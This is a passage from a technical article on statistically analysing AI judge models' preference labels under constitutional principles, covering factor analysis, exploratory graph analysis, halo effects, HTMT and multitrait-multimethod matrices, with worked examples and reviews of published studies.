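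Ordinary correlations can also produce factors unrelated to content or wording. Suppose the judge chooses X on 50 per cent of pairs under one principle and on 90 per cent under another. Even if both sets of labels reflect the same tendency and differ only in threshold, they correlate at only 0.33. Labels from two principles that both give 90 per cent can correlate at up to 1. Items with similar rates therefore correlate more highly, according to lecture notes from the Personality Project, and a factor analysis may group them for that reason alone. The psychologist Brian O'Connor warns against using one form of parallel analysis, a method for choosing the number of factors, on single items because such factors can still emerge.

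Randomly choosing which response in each pair is X largely prevents this, because the labeler then picks X in about half the pairs under every principle. The problem returns if the analyst codes "chose the first response" as 1 and position bias is stronger under some principles than others. Tetrachoric correlations help in that case because they allow a separate threshold for each principle.

### How a wording factor can go unnoticed

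The usual ways of choosing the number of factors rely on eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each factor accounts for, in units of one principle's variance. The Kaiser-Guttman rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis keeps factors whose eigenvalues exceed the corresponding eigenvalues from random data of the same size.

In the running example, suppose the constructs are uncorrelated, all nine principles load 0.7 on their construct, and the three negative ones also load 0.4 on a wording factor. Principles for the same construct then correlate at 0.49, negative principles for different constructs at 0.16, and all others at zero. The eigenvalues are 2.10, 1.93, 1.93, 0.71 and five smaller ones. The data have four factors, but the Kaiser-Guttman rule keeps only the three with eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis in its common form also keeps three, because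 the fourth eigenvalue from random data is close to 1. The wording factor's eigenvalue would reach 1 only if its loadings were 0.7, as high as those of the constructs.

In other data, the same rules err in the opposite direction. *Exploratory graph analysis* (Golino and Epskamp, 2017) cites a simulation in which the Kaiser-Guttman rule kept too many factors in about 90 per cent of 10,000 data sets. Parallel analysis tends to keep too few when factors correlate strongly or have few items each, as is the case for a wording factor with three principles.

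After choosing how many factors to use, the analyst rotates them. Many sets of loadings reproduce the same correlations equally well, and rotation selects one in which each principle depends strongly on as few factors as possible. Rotations that let the factors correlate, such as oblimin, suit principles better than those that keep them uncorrelated, because a more honest response may also tend to be more helpful.

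Rotation can't recover a factor the analyst left out, but the residual correlations can reveal it. These are the differences between the observed correlations and those the factors reproduce. In the example, three factors account for more than half of the 0.16 correlation between negative principles. A residual of about 0.07 remains between each pair of these principles, and the other residuals are at most about half that size. Three larger positive residuals, all between negatively worded principles, are a reason to suspect a wording factor. But with 1,000 response pairs, the sampling error of a single correlation is about 0.05, so chance can obscure the pattern.

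### Exploratory Graph Analysis

Golino and Epskamp developed Exploratory Graph Analysis (EGA) as another way to find the number of factors. It turns the correlations into a network in which each principle is a point. The line between two points represents their partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains when the other principles are held constant. A statistical penalty, the graphical LASSO, sets small partial correlations to zero. An algorithm called walktrap then finds densely connected groups of points by taking short random walks along the lines, which tend to stay within a group. EGA counts each group as one factor.

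Golino and Epskamp compared exploratory graph analysis (EGA) with six other methods on 32,000 simulated data sets. The items were binary and split at the mean, much like labels with a randomly designated X. EGA did about as well as parallel analysis in many conditions. It was the only method that recovered four factors correlated at 0.7, with 100 per cent accuracy at 5,000 observations.

The argument that clusters in exploratory graph analysis (EGA) correspond to factors assumes that each item depends on only one factor. A principle worded "less dishonest" may depend on both honesty and negative wording, but EGA assigns it to only one cluster. This makes EGA less suitable for finding wording effects, although the guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* list the automatic assignment among its advantages, along with not needing rotation.

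In the running example, "less dishonest" has a partial correlation of 0.34 with each of the other two honesty principles and 0.19 with each of the other two negative principles. Walktrap would probably return three clusters, one for each construct. The network would still show the lines between negative principles, but an analyst who reported only the clusters would conclude that wording had no effect.

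### When different wordings count as redundant

Researchers often combine EGA with Unique Variable Analysis (UVA), which looks for items so similar that keeping both adds little. Its measure, weighted topological overlap, is described in *An Experimental Study of Dimension Reduction Methods on Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) as the similarity between two points' connections in the network. For principles i and j,

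overlap = (aᵢⱼ + Σ aᵢᵤaᵤⱼ) / (min(kᵢ, kⱼ) + 1 − |aᵢⱼ|)

where a is the partial correlation between two principles, k is the sum of a principle's partial correlations with all others, and the sum Σ runs over every third principle u. The software documentation for EGAnet's *Unique Variable Analysis* recommends a cut-off of 0.25. Above it, the software can merge the items or remove all but one.

With the partial correlations above and the weakest lines set to zero, "more honest" and "less dishonest" overlap by 0.34, so UVA treats them as redundant. The person form also overlaps with both by more than 0.25. If the analyst lets the software remove redundant items, only one of the three honesty principles remains, and there are no wordings left to compare. UVA is useful for shortening a constitution, but a study of wording effects should keep all the principles and report their overlaps.

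EGA has a correction for wording effects, but it was designed for questionnaires. In *Dimensionality assessment in the presence of wording effects*, Garcia-Pardina, Abad and colleagues (2024) address the problem of people answering regular and reversed items inconsistently, for example because they agree with everything. They estimate a factor with equal loadings on all items before reverse scoring, subtract it from the correlations, and run EGA on what remains. This accurately recovered the number of substantive factors in their simulations, and EGAnet implements it as *Random-Intercept EGA*.

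None of the nine principles is reversed, so a factor with equal loadings on all of them would represent the judge's tendency to prefer X under every principle. That tendency may be a real judgement that X is the better response, so subtracting it would remove content. Adding a reversed principle, such as "Choose the more dishonest response", and leaving its labels unreversed would make the method usable, but the factor would then capture a tendency to choose X regardless of the question, for instance because X always came first. A factor that affects only the negative principles needs a different model.

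### 185 principles and one judge

The closest existing study, *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), applied both EGA and UVA to a judge model's choices. The study collected 495 statements about desirable or undesirable behaviour and kept 185. These came from Anthropic's older constitution, statements crowdsourced in the 2023 public-input project, a "Good for Humanity" list on existential risk, surveys of human values, and attributes that Jigsaw uses to measure civility online. A language model rewrote each statement as "Choose the response that ...", and 88.5 per cent of the rewrites needed no further changes.

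The judge, Llama-3-8B, applied every principle to 1,800 conversations from five datasets with recorded human preferences. Each conversation had one user message and two possible responses. This produced 333,000 labels, one for each combination of principle and conversation. There was only one judge, one prompt format and one run, so the effects of the principles cannot be separated from the judge's quirks or noise.

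The team first checked whether the judge followed principles at all. They wrote 50 examples to test ten principles. Each example had one response that its principle should favour, and the judge saw the responses in both orders. It picked the intended response 90.0 per cent of the time when given the matching principle, and still did so 77.1 per cent of the time when given principles tested by other examples.

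Kyrychenko and colleagues attribute the second figure mostly to the principles' breadth, since many also applied to questions written for other principles. The judge may also have preferred the intended responses for general reasons, such as their quality. Either way, the judge kept about two thirds of its advantage over guessing (27.1 of 40 percentage points) when it read the wrong principle. The check shows that the judge can follow a principle, but much of its agreement with the intended answer doesn't depend on which principle it gets.

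For the main analysis, the team coded a label as 1 if it matched the human choice, as 57.8 per cent did on average. By the earlier calculation, the assignment of 1s and 0s can affect the correlations, although the team states that it does not affect the analysis. The effect is small here because agreement is so close to 50 per cent: coding by a randomly designated response would raise a typical correlation by only about 0.02. Differences in agreement rates between principles are also a modest problem. The rates ranged from 51.1 to 62.5 per cent, so even the two principles furthest apart could correlate at up to 0.79.

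### Six factors that follow the sources

Kyrychenko and colleagues ran EGA on 500 resampled versions of the data, and the typical network had six clusters. They then estimated how much each factor raised the odds of matching the human choice compared with random guessing.

| Factor | Name given by Kyrychenko and colleagues | Main source of its principles | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harm minimization, reliability, and balance | Crowdsourced statements | 1.58 |
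| 2 | Nuance, respect, and general human values | General human values, Jigsaw attributes | 1.70 |
| 3 | Human safety and existential risk minimization | "Good for Humanity" list | 1.63 |
| 4 | Diverse principles | Survey items on specific values | 1.81 |
| 5 | AI neutrality, content caution, and cultural sensitivity | Anthropic's constitution | 1.39 |
| 6 | Ethics, freedoms, and rights | Anthropic's constitution | 1.86 |

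The factors follow the source lists almost exactly, even though the lists cover overlapping subjects. The principle that favours the response that "presents less of an overall threat to humanity" is in factor 5. The same principle with "indicates" instead of "presents" is in factor 3. A crowdsourced principle, "least threatens humanity", is in factor 1. Differences in meaning or wording don't plausibly explain why these three are in separate factors.

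Response order might explain why principles from the same list mostly share a factor. Kyrychenko and colleagues randomized the order, but they don't say whether they drew a new one for every principle. If they drew it once for each list, position bias would correlate the labels within a list, as in the earlier calculation, but not between lists. A few Anthropic principles joined the factor of another list, and each has an identical or nearly identical counterpart in that list. That fits the explanation only if the team labelled the matching principles together. Repeating the study with a new order for each call would show whether response order is responsible.

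### What the selection kept

To shorten the list, Kyrychenko and colleagues kept principles that were not redundant, that fell into the same cluster in over 90 per cent of the resampled networks, and that were connected strongly enough to that cluster. Of the 14 that remained, seven belong to factor 2, four to factor 3 and three to factor 4. Half the factors therefore have no principle in the final set, including factor 6, which had the highest odds of matching human choices. The criteria measure how stable and well connected a principle is within the network, which has little to do with whether a developer would want an assistant to follow it. One of the 14, for example, favours the response that gives the user power to make other people do what the user wants.

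The team also applied the procedure to the 58 Anthropic principles, using 300 conversations about harmlessness, and kept 15 for training. Four of these 15 favour the response "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to" some group, such as a non-western audience or people with a non-western education. Keeping all four is surprising, because UVA should remove near-duplicates.

The judge may really have distinguished between the groups. But the overlap measure can also miss duplicates when there are several of them. Suppose every pair of the four principles correlates at 0.8. The partial correlation for each pair is only 0.31, because it holds the other two principles constant. If each principle also has weak connections outside the group that add up to 0.5, and no two of the four connect to the same outside principle, the overlap is 0.235, which is below the cut-off. With only 300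 conversations, sampling error alone could push the overlap below the cut-off.

A survey designer would probably have noticed the repeated stem by reading the items. The R package *semanticfa* (2026) allows a more systematic check because it factor-analyses the text of a scale without any responses. Running it on the principles before collecting labels would show which ones have similar text, but not whether the similarity is in phrasing or meaning.

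### The advantage of positive wording

Two of the researchers classified every principle as positive or negative, and as describing a trait or a behaviour. They then used a logistic regression that accounted for differences between principles and between conversations to predict whether a label matched the human choice. The odds ratio was 1.27 for positive wording (95 per cent interval 1.22 to 1.32) and 0.95 for trait wording.

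In describing the first result, Kyrychenko and colleagues say that positive principles are 27 per cent more likely to match human preferences. But this figure comes from an odds ratio, which multiplies the odds of a match rather than its probability. Agreement of 57.8 per cent corresponds to odds of 1.37, and multiplying these by 1.27 gives 1.74, or agreement of 63.5 per cent. The advantage is therefore about six percentage points, which makes a match about 10 per cent more likely. This is still considerable, since the best and worst principles are only 11.4 points apart. For traits, the same calculation gives a disadvantage of about one point.

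Wording may not have caused the difference. The paper illustrates the contrast with "most reliable" and "least unreliable", but its list has no negatively worded principle about reliability to compare with "demonstrates reliability". The principle with the highest agreement is about helping the user care for people close to them. Those with the lowest are about avoiding building a relationship with the user, giving medical advice or giving financial advice. People who want an answer to their question may well reject a response that withholds advice, however the principle is phrased.

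The classification also mixes wording with content. A principle favouring "control or dominance over people and resources" counts as negative, perhaps because dominance is undesirable, although it contains no negation. One that "ensures the user never makes other people angry" counts as positive even though it contains "never".

The prompt may also have contributed. It gave the judge three solved examples before each comparison, with principles about emphasizing creativity, talking more about climate change, and encouraging people to go to work. All three principles are positive and describe behaviour, the two forms that did better in the regression, and none of the examples showed how to apply a "least" principle. Repeating the study with mixed examples, or with none, would show how much of the six points is due to the examples.

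The best evidence of a wording effect in *C3AI* comes from another part of the paper and concerns the order of adjectives rather than negation. The same judge compared the responses of a model trained on the constitution with those of an untrained baseline on 300 user messages. It preferred the trained model's response on 57.7 per cent of them under "most harmless, helpful, and honest", but on only 33.7 per cent under "the most helpful, honest, and harmless". The two principles mean practically the same thing, yet at least 72 of the 300 choices must have changed. With a second trained model, the figures were 58.0 and 32.0 per cent. The judge may have given most weight to the first adjective, which would favour models trained for harmlessness when that adjective was "harmless". Both principles are in factor 6, so a large wording effect can occur within a single factor.

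### Could the factors be wording factors?

Kyrychenko and colleagues list the wording and factor of 20 Anthropic principles. Factor 5 has eight negatively worded principles and two positively worded ones, while factor 6 has one negative and six positive. The other three principles belong to factors 1 and 3. Factors 5 and 6 could therefore simply reflect negative and positive wording.

But the 20 principles are the ten on which the trained models did best and the ten on which they did worst, so they are not a representative sample, and the trained models did better on negative principles. Four of the eight negative principles in factor 5 are the cultural-sensitivity principles with the same stem, so they are not really independent examples. Wording also cannot explain the whole division, because factor 6 includes clearly negative principles from outside this selection, such as one that begins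 with "least dishonest, abusive, harmful, misleading" and another about minimizing toxicity and racism.

The principles' content could explain the rest, or all of it. The principles in factor 5 are mostly about restraint, such as not offending anyone, not assuming things about the user or not sounding like a doctor. Those in factor 6 are mostly about supporting rights or being friendly. Wording and content vary together because it is natural to describe restraint with "least" and "avoids" and support with "most" and "encourages".

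*PhDGPT* (2024), which examines how language models answer psychological questionnaires, compares clusters of items with a questionnaire's intended subscales using purity, the share of items that belong to the most common category in their cluster. If the nine principles of the running example cluster by construct, purity is 100 per cent for construct and 33 per cent for wording form. If they cluster by wording form, the figures are reversed. But in a constitution where all the principles about restraint are worded negatively and all those about rights are worded positively, purity can be 100 per cent for both, so it can't show whether construct or wording produced the clusters. Collecting more response pairs wouldn't change that.

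Rewriting the principles would help show whether wording or content explains the factors. For example, "least likely to be viewed as harmful or offensive to a non-western audience" could become "most likely to be viewed as considerate by a non-western audience", and "most supportive of freedom of thought" could become "least restrictive of freedom of thought". The judge would then label the same pairs under the old and new versions, with the response order redrawn for each call. If the rewritten principles moved to the other factor, the likely cause would be wording, and if they stayed with their originals, it would be content. A principle might also end up between the two clusters, correlated with its original because of its content and with the other factor because of its wording. EGA would still assign it to one cluster, so the analyst should also look at the correlations.

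## Testing whether one overall preference lies behind separate criteria

Labels from different principles can also correlate because the judge model forms one overall impression of a response pair and reports it under every principle. This is called the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites research on it in human raters going back to 1920. The halo effect could explain why the judge in *C3AI* usually picked the intended response even when it read the wrong principle. In the extreme case, criteria meant to be distinct yield nearly the same judgments, which AI researchers call factor collapse.

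The basic equation needs one more term for this:

tᵢⱼ = λⱼCᵢ + δⱼGᵢ + γⱼWᵢ + eᵢⱼ

G is how much better response A seems than B overall, and δ is how strongly a principle's labels depend on that impression.

### How an overall impression hides or imitates a wording effect

Suppose all nine principles in the running example load 0.6 on the overall impression and 0.5 on their own construct, and the three negative ones also load 0.4 on a wording factor. Principles for the same construct then correlate at 0.61 and principles for different constructs at 0.36, except that two negative principles for different constructs correlate at 0.52. The eigenvalues are 4.49, 1.09, 1.09, 0.60 and five smaller ones, so the first factor accounts for half the variance. The eigenvalue for wording falls from 0.71 in the earlier example to 0.60, although the wording loadings are the same, so the usual rules are even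 more likely to miss the wording factor. If the loadings on the overall impression were 0.9, only 19 per cent of the variance would remain for construct, wording and noise together.

An overall impression can also look like a wording factor. A judge that has trouble applying "less unhelpful" may instead choose the response it prefers overall. Suppose negative principles load 0.5 on the overall impression and positive ones 0.3, and there is no wording factor. Two negative principles for different constructs would then correlate at 0.25, and two positive ones at 0.09. A wording factor with loadings of 0.4 would produce the same gap of 0.16.

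Correlations between a positive and a negative principle for different constructs can distinguish the two cases. If the negative principles depend more on the overall impression, these correlations are 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If all principles depend on it equally, at 0.3, and the negative ones also share a wording factor, they are 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The difference is about one standard error of a single tetrachoric correlation with 1,000 response pairs, so the analyst should average over all such correlations. The phrasing changes the labels in both cases, but in the first it does so by making the judge rely more on its general preference.

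### Three factors from 12,000 judgments

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) carried out an early factor analysis of a judge's criteria. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult questions in which a judge compares each AI system's answers with those of a baseline system. GPT-4o, as the judge, rated the answers on five criteria, using a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". From 12,000 judgments, the team extracted three uncorrelated factors, which they named quality, accuracy and brevity.

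| Criterion | Quality | Accuracy | Brevity | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 99.5% |
| Completeness | 0.84 | 0.36 | −0.31 | 92.8% |
| Style | 0.81 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 86.6% |
| Conciseness | −0.10 | −0.02 | 0.60 | 36.9% |
| Safety | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 4.1% |

Together the factors explain about 64 per cent of the variance, and the quality factor alone explains about 41 per cent. The loadings imply correlations of 0.81 to 0.90 between correctness, completeness and style. This looks like an overall impression, but it didn't extend to every criterion. Conciseness and completeness correlate at about −0.28, as one would expect if the judge can tell short answers from thorough ones.

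The distinction between quality and accuracy is less trustworthy. A model with three factors and five criteria has 17 free parameters, but the data contain only 15 variances and correlations. Many different sets of loadings would therefore fit equally well.

Feuer and colleagues were troubled that safety seemed to measure something almost unrelated to the other criteria. A simpler explanation is that few of the questions raised safety issues. The judge's prompt included an instruction to call a tie when in doubt, and most systems got nearly identical safety scores. When a criterion hardly varies, much of the variation left in its labels may be noise.

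In the same study, safety scores had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with the overall score across four judges. The two results are compatible because this correlation compares AI systems' average scores, and averaging removes noise. Suppose a tenth of the variance in each of two criteria reflects differences between systems that both criteria share, and the rest is unrelated. The criteria then correlate at 0.1 in single judgments. After averaging over 500 questions, the unrelated part shrinks to 0.9/500 = 0.0018, and the correlation across systems becomes 0.1/0.1018, or 0.98. Preference labels train a model one response pair at a time, so the correlation between single judgments is the relevant one for AI feedback.

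### Near-identical criteria and unexplained verdicts

A year later, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, extended the analysis to four judges on the same benchmark. Each judge rated the five criteria and gave an overall verdict in a single reply. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlations between most criteria were above 0.93. The team concluded that the judges could not meaningfully distinguish the criteria.

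They also asked whether the overall verdict follows from the criteria, a property they call schematic adherence. For judgment i, with criterion scores f and overall verdict o, they fitted

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

and a second version that adds the square of each score and the product of every two scores. For each version, R² is the share of variance in the verdicts that the equation explains:

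R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

Here ôᵢ is the predicted verdict and ō is the average verdict. Schematic adherence is the larger of the two R² values, and the rest of the variance is unexplained.

| Judge | R², linear | R², with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 0.46 | 0.48 | 51.9% |
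| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 0.26 | 0.29 | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 | 87.4–90.5% |

The two findings are hard to reconcile if both describe single judgments. Suppose the five criteria all correlate at 0.93 and the judge bases its verdict on a different one for each question. The average of the five criterion scores would still explain about 94 per cent of the variance in the verdicts. A judge with a single overall preference should therefore give very predictable verdicts, but most of these judges did not. The correlations above 0.93 probably describe the average scores of whole systems, which can be nearly identical across criteria even when single judgments differ.

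A judge may also show low adherence while following its instructions. The prompt included an instruction to consider how much each criterion matters for the particular task before giving a verdict. A judge could therefore give more weight to correctness for mathematics and to style for poetry, but an equation with one set of weights would leave that difference unexplained. Unreadable scores may also have lowered adherence for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Without reasoning, 13 to 17 per cent of its judgments contained no readable score, and the team entered these as ties. All four judges are old, so their adherence figures are a poor guide to current judges.

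Feuer and colleagues add that the benchmark's final ranking hides the disorder. Once they converted the judgments to Elo scores, which rate systems by their wins and losses, the criteria explained 99.8 per cent of the variance with the linear equation and 100 per cent with the longer one. However, if each system contributes one score, the longer equation is guaranteed to fit perfectly, because it has 21 coefficients and the benchmark's first set has only 12 systems.

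An analyst can apply the idea to AI feedback by adding a tenth prompt that requests the better response without naming any principle. If this overall label predicts the honesty labels as well as it predicts the helpfulness labels, both sets may reflect one preference. Holding the overall label constant to see which correlations remain can create new ones. If honesty and helpfulness are unrelated and each correlates at 0.5 with the overall label, their partial correlation is −0.33, because a response that is preferred overall despite being less honest is probably more helpful.

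### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Measures of different constructs should be distinguishable from one another, a property called discriminant validity. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) tests it by comparing correlations between constructs with correlations within them:

HTMT = mean correlation between constructs / √(mean correlation within the first × mean correlation within the second)

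The means are usually calculated from absolute values. *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)* (2020) treats a ratio below 0.85 as evidence that two constructs are distinct.

In the running example, eight of the nine correlations between the honesty and harmlessness principles are 0.36, and the ninth, between the two negative principles, is 0.52. Their mean is 0.38. The mean within each construct is 0.61, so HTMT is 0.62. Without the wording factor it would be 0.59. A wording effect therefore barely changes HTMT when every construct has the same mix of wordings.

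An unequal mix of positive and negative wording changes HTMT much more. If an analyst had only negative principles for both constructs, HTMT would be 0.52/0.77, or 0.68. With only positive principles for honesty and only negative ones for harmlessness, it would be 0.53. The constructs and the judge are the same in both cases, but the constructs look more distinct in the second because their principles are worded in opposite directions. This is a risk with constitutions, where principles about restraint tend to be worded negatively and those about support positively.

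Shared wording can also make a general factor look stronger. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines 37 language models answering questionnaires as simulated survey respondents. On average, 67 per cent of the pairs of subscales that should have been distinct exceeded the 0.85 limit. The response logs show that models sometimes gave the same answer across two subscales because the items used similar words. These models were simulating people rather than judging responses, but a judge could be affected by shared phrasing in a similar way, since all nine principles begin with "Choose the response that".

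HTMT also needs enough rows. In the 2025 study, Feuer and colleagues treat the benchmark's questions as items and compute correlations across AI systems, but the first set has only 11 systems besides the baseline. With so few, even unrelated scores have an average absolute correlation of about 0.25. If the judge answered at random, the correlations between and within criteria would both be near 0.25, so HTMT would be near 1, as if the criteria were identical. The study's figures for internal consistency have a different problem, which is too many items. With 500 items, an average correlation of 0.02 is enough for a coefficient of 0.91, which supports Zhu's doubts about such coefficients.

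### When better responses are better at everything

Criteria can correlate highly because the systems being judged differ in overall quality, even if the judge makes no error. The systems in the 2025 study's first set ranged from OPT-125m, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT-4. Any competent judge would find the weakest system's answers less correct, less complete and worse written than those of the strongest.

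Correlated criteria can also be worth keeping. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), five criteria correlated at 0.45 to 0.74 over 210 attempts at consulting tasks, and the evaluators suspected that only two or three factors lay behind them. Each criterion still added information to the decision whether to accept a piece of work, since a response can be good in most respects and fail on one that matters.

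Separating halo from real differences in quality requires an estimate of those differences. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models score 977 Portuguese exam essays on five competencies. The judges' average raw correlations between competencies ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but Sunkavalli does not count these as evidence of halo, because good writers tend to do well on all five. Sunkavalli instead used a measurement model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency, then correlated the residuals. These correlations averaged 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

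This seemed to match or exceed the halo of trained human raters, but the human figures came from different essays scored with a different rubric. When Sunkavalli had the models score the same English essays as the humans, on the same traits, the models showed less halo. On one set of essays, the median for the models was 0.19, against 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, against 0.53 and 0.59.

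The human figures were only 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli fitted the measurement model to human scores alone, so Sunkavalli considers the comparison unresolved. An analyst comparing halo between judge models should at least fit one measurement model to all the judges together and use the same response pairs.

### Scoring one criterion at a time

The running example uses a separate call for each principle because rating everything in one reply may increase the correlations. Feuer and colleagues tested this by having judges rate only correctness, conciseness or style, against two baseline systems. The scores changed greatly but the ranking of the systems stayed largely the same, and the team concluded that rating everything in one reply had not caused the failures.

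That is reasonable for correlations between systems, which depend on the rankings. It may not hold for single judgments, where the criteria could become much more distinct without changing which system ranks first. The test also left out completeness and safety, so it cannot show whether completeness separates from correctness and style, the two criteria that completeness most resembled in 2024.

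Sunkavalli's essay study tested this more directly by having six of the cheaper models score each competency in a separate call. The median residual correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. This suggests that about half of the halo came from scoring all the competencies in one call, while the rest remained even when the model could not see its other scores. However, the test was exploratory and used essay scores rather than preference labels.

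Reducing halo does not necessarily make labels more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two procedures for three inexpensive 2026 models on nine human-labelled datasets. Accuracy differed clearly in only four of the 27 comparisons. Judging the whole rubric at once was better in two of these, and separate calls were better in the other two. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much in total. They are worth the money in a study of wording, which examines the correlations, but a developer who only wants accurate labels has less reason to pay for them.

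### Response pairs in which the criteria conflict

The most convincing way to detect an overall impression is to use response pairs in which different principles favor different responses. If one response is more honest and the other more helpful, a judge that picks the same response on honesty and helpfulness must be wrong about one of them.

An analyst can build such pairs by editing. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one aspect of quality, and found that language models confused the criteria. Feuer and colleagues (2024) edited the answers of the best-performing system in their study. Its overall score fell by 96 per cent when a model rewrote the answers in a sarcastic tone, but by only 13 per cent when the researchers made one important fact in each answer wrong. The comparison is uneven, since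 the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error affected one statement. Still, pairing a sarcastic correct answer with a polite wrong one would be a good test of whether a judge can separate correctness from style.

The alternative is to search for natural conflicts. Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Crit*, collected responses to questions about images and had three people compare each pair on one criterion at a time. Their 425 pairs include 315 in which the human choices conflict between criteria. The annotation took 289 hours. They use three measures:

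- *Pluralistic accuracy* is the share of pairs on which the judge matches the human choice under every criterion.
- *Trade-off sensitivity* is the share of pairs with a conflict on which the judge gives different answers to at least one conflicting pair of criteria.
- The *conflict matching rate* is the share of conflicting pairs of criteria on which the judge gets both answers right.

A judge with only one overall preference scores zero on trade-off sensitivity and on the conflict matching rate. But random guessing gives a trade-off sensitivity of at least 50 per cent, so a high value can mean only that the judge is noisy. The conflict matching rate is more informative, because guessing yields only 25 per cent. The strongest commercial models in 2025 reached a pluralistic accuracy of 32.8 per cent on open-ended tasks and 53.2 per cent on reasoning tasks, where guessing would give about 10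 per cent. The test was harder than one on ordinary data, because the team had discarded every pair on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality.

In the running example, the 1,000 pairs could be split into four groups of 250. In the first group, human annotators prefer the same response for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness. In each of the other three, they prefer one response for two of the constructs and the opposite response for the third, which is a different construct in each group. Any two constructs then conflict on exactly half the pairs, so by the earlier formula their human labels correlate at 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0. If the judge's labels under both principles follow its overall preference on a third of the pairs and match on half of the rest, agreement is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.67, and the labels correlate at 0.33.

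When real differences in quality are balanced out in this way, halo raises the correlations between all principles for different constructs, while a wording factor raises only those between negatively worded ones. The loadings from this dataset don't carry over to ordinary pairs, in which honesty and helpfulness may well be correlated, so the analyst also needs labels for a random sample of ordinary pairs.

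## Comparing constructs and wordings in a multitrait-multimethod matrix

In the running example, "less dishonest" shares its construct with "more honest" and its wording form with "less harmful". The judge's labels under "less dishonest" should agree more with those under "more honest" if it follows the construct, and more with those under "less harmful" if it reacts mainly to phrasing. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske generalized this comparison in 1959 with the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations between measures of several traits, with each trait measured by several methods. Here the traits are the three constructs and the methods are the three wording forms.

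### The matrix and its criteria

Nine principles give 36 correlations. Nine of these are between different wordings of the same construct, nine are between different constructs in the same wording, and 18 are between principles that differ in both.

To fill in the matrix, suppose that every principle loads 0.7 on its construct and 0.4 on a factor for its wording form. The constructs correlate at 0.3, and the wording factors are unrelated to each other and to the constructs. Then:

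same construct, different wording = 0.7² = 0.49

different construct, same wording = 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.4² = 0.307

both different = 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.147

The table shows the positive and negative forms. The person form would add three rows with the same pattern.

| | Honesty, positive | Harmlessness, positive | Helpfulness, positive | Honesty, negative | Harmlessness, negative | Helpfulness, negative |
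|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, positive | (0.65) | | | | | |
| Harmlessness, positive | 0.307 | (0.65) | | | | |
| Helpfulness, positive | 0.307 | 0.307 | (0.65) | | | |
| Honesty, negative | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.147 | (0.65) | | |
| Harmlessness, negative | 0.147 | 0.49 | 0.147 | 0.307 | (0.65) | |
| Helpfulness, negative | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0.49 | 0.307 | 0.307 | (0.65) |

The numbers in brackets are correlations between repeated runs of the same principle. They equal 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.65 if the residual is all noise, and are higher if part of it is repeatable.

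Campbell and Fiske looked first for convergent validity, which is agreement between different measures of the same construct. The correlations of 0.49 should be clearly above zero and reasonably large. For discriminant validity, they had three further criteria:

- Correlations between different wordings of the same construct should be higher than those between principles that differ in both construct and wording.
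- They should also be higher than correlations between different constructs in the same wording.
- The constructs should be related in the same pattern under every wording. If honesty is closer to helpfulness than to harmlessness under positive wording, the same should be true under negative wording.

This matrix meets all the criteria. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies all of them to tests of AI systems, except the requirement of a constant pattern.

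### When wording outweighs the construct

Now suppose the principles load only 0.5 on their construct and 0.7 on their wording factor, while the constructs still correlate at 0.3.

| Correlation | Construct 0.7, wording 0.4 | Construct 0.5, wording 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct, different wording | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Different construct, same wording | 0.307 | 0.565 |
| Both different | 0.147 | 0.075 |
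| Same principle, repeated run (minimum) | 0.65 | 0.74 |

With the stronger wording factor, "less dishonest" correlates much more strongly with "less harmful" than with "more honest". An analyst who looked only at correlations between different wordings would miss this, because the values of 0.25 for the same construct and 0.075 for different constructs seem fine. Repeated runs wouldn't reveal the problem either, since their results agree even more when wording dominates.

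If the labels are evenly split choices, the first three correlations shrink to 0.33, 0.20 and 0.09 in the first column and to 0.16, 0.38 and 0.05 in the second, but their order stays the same.

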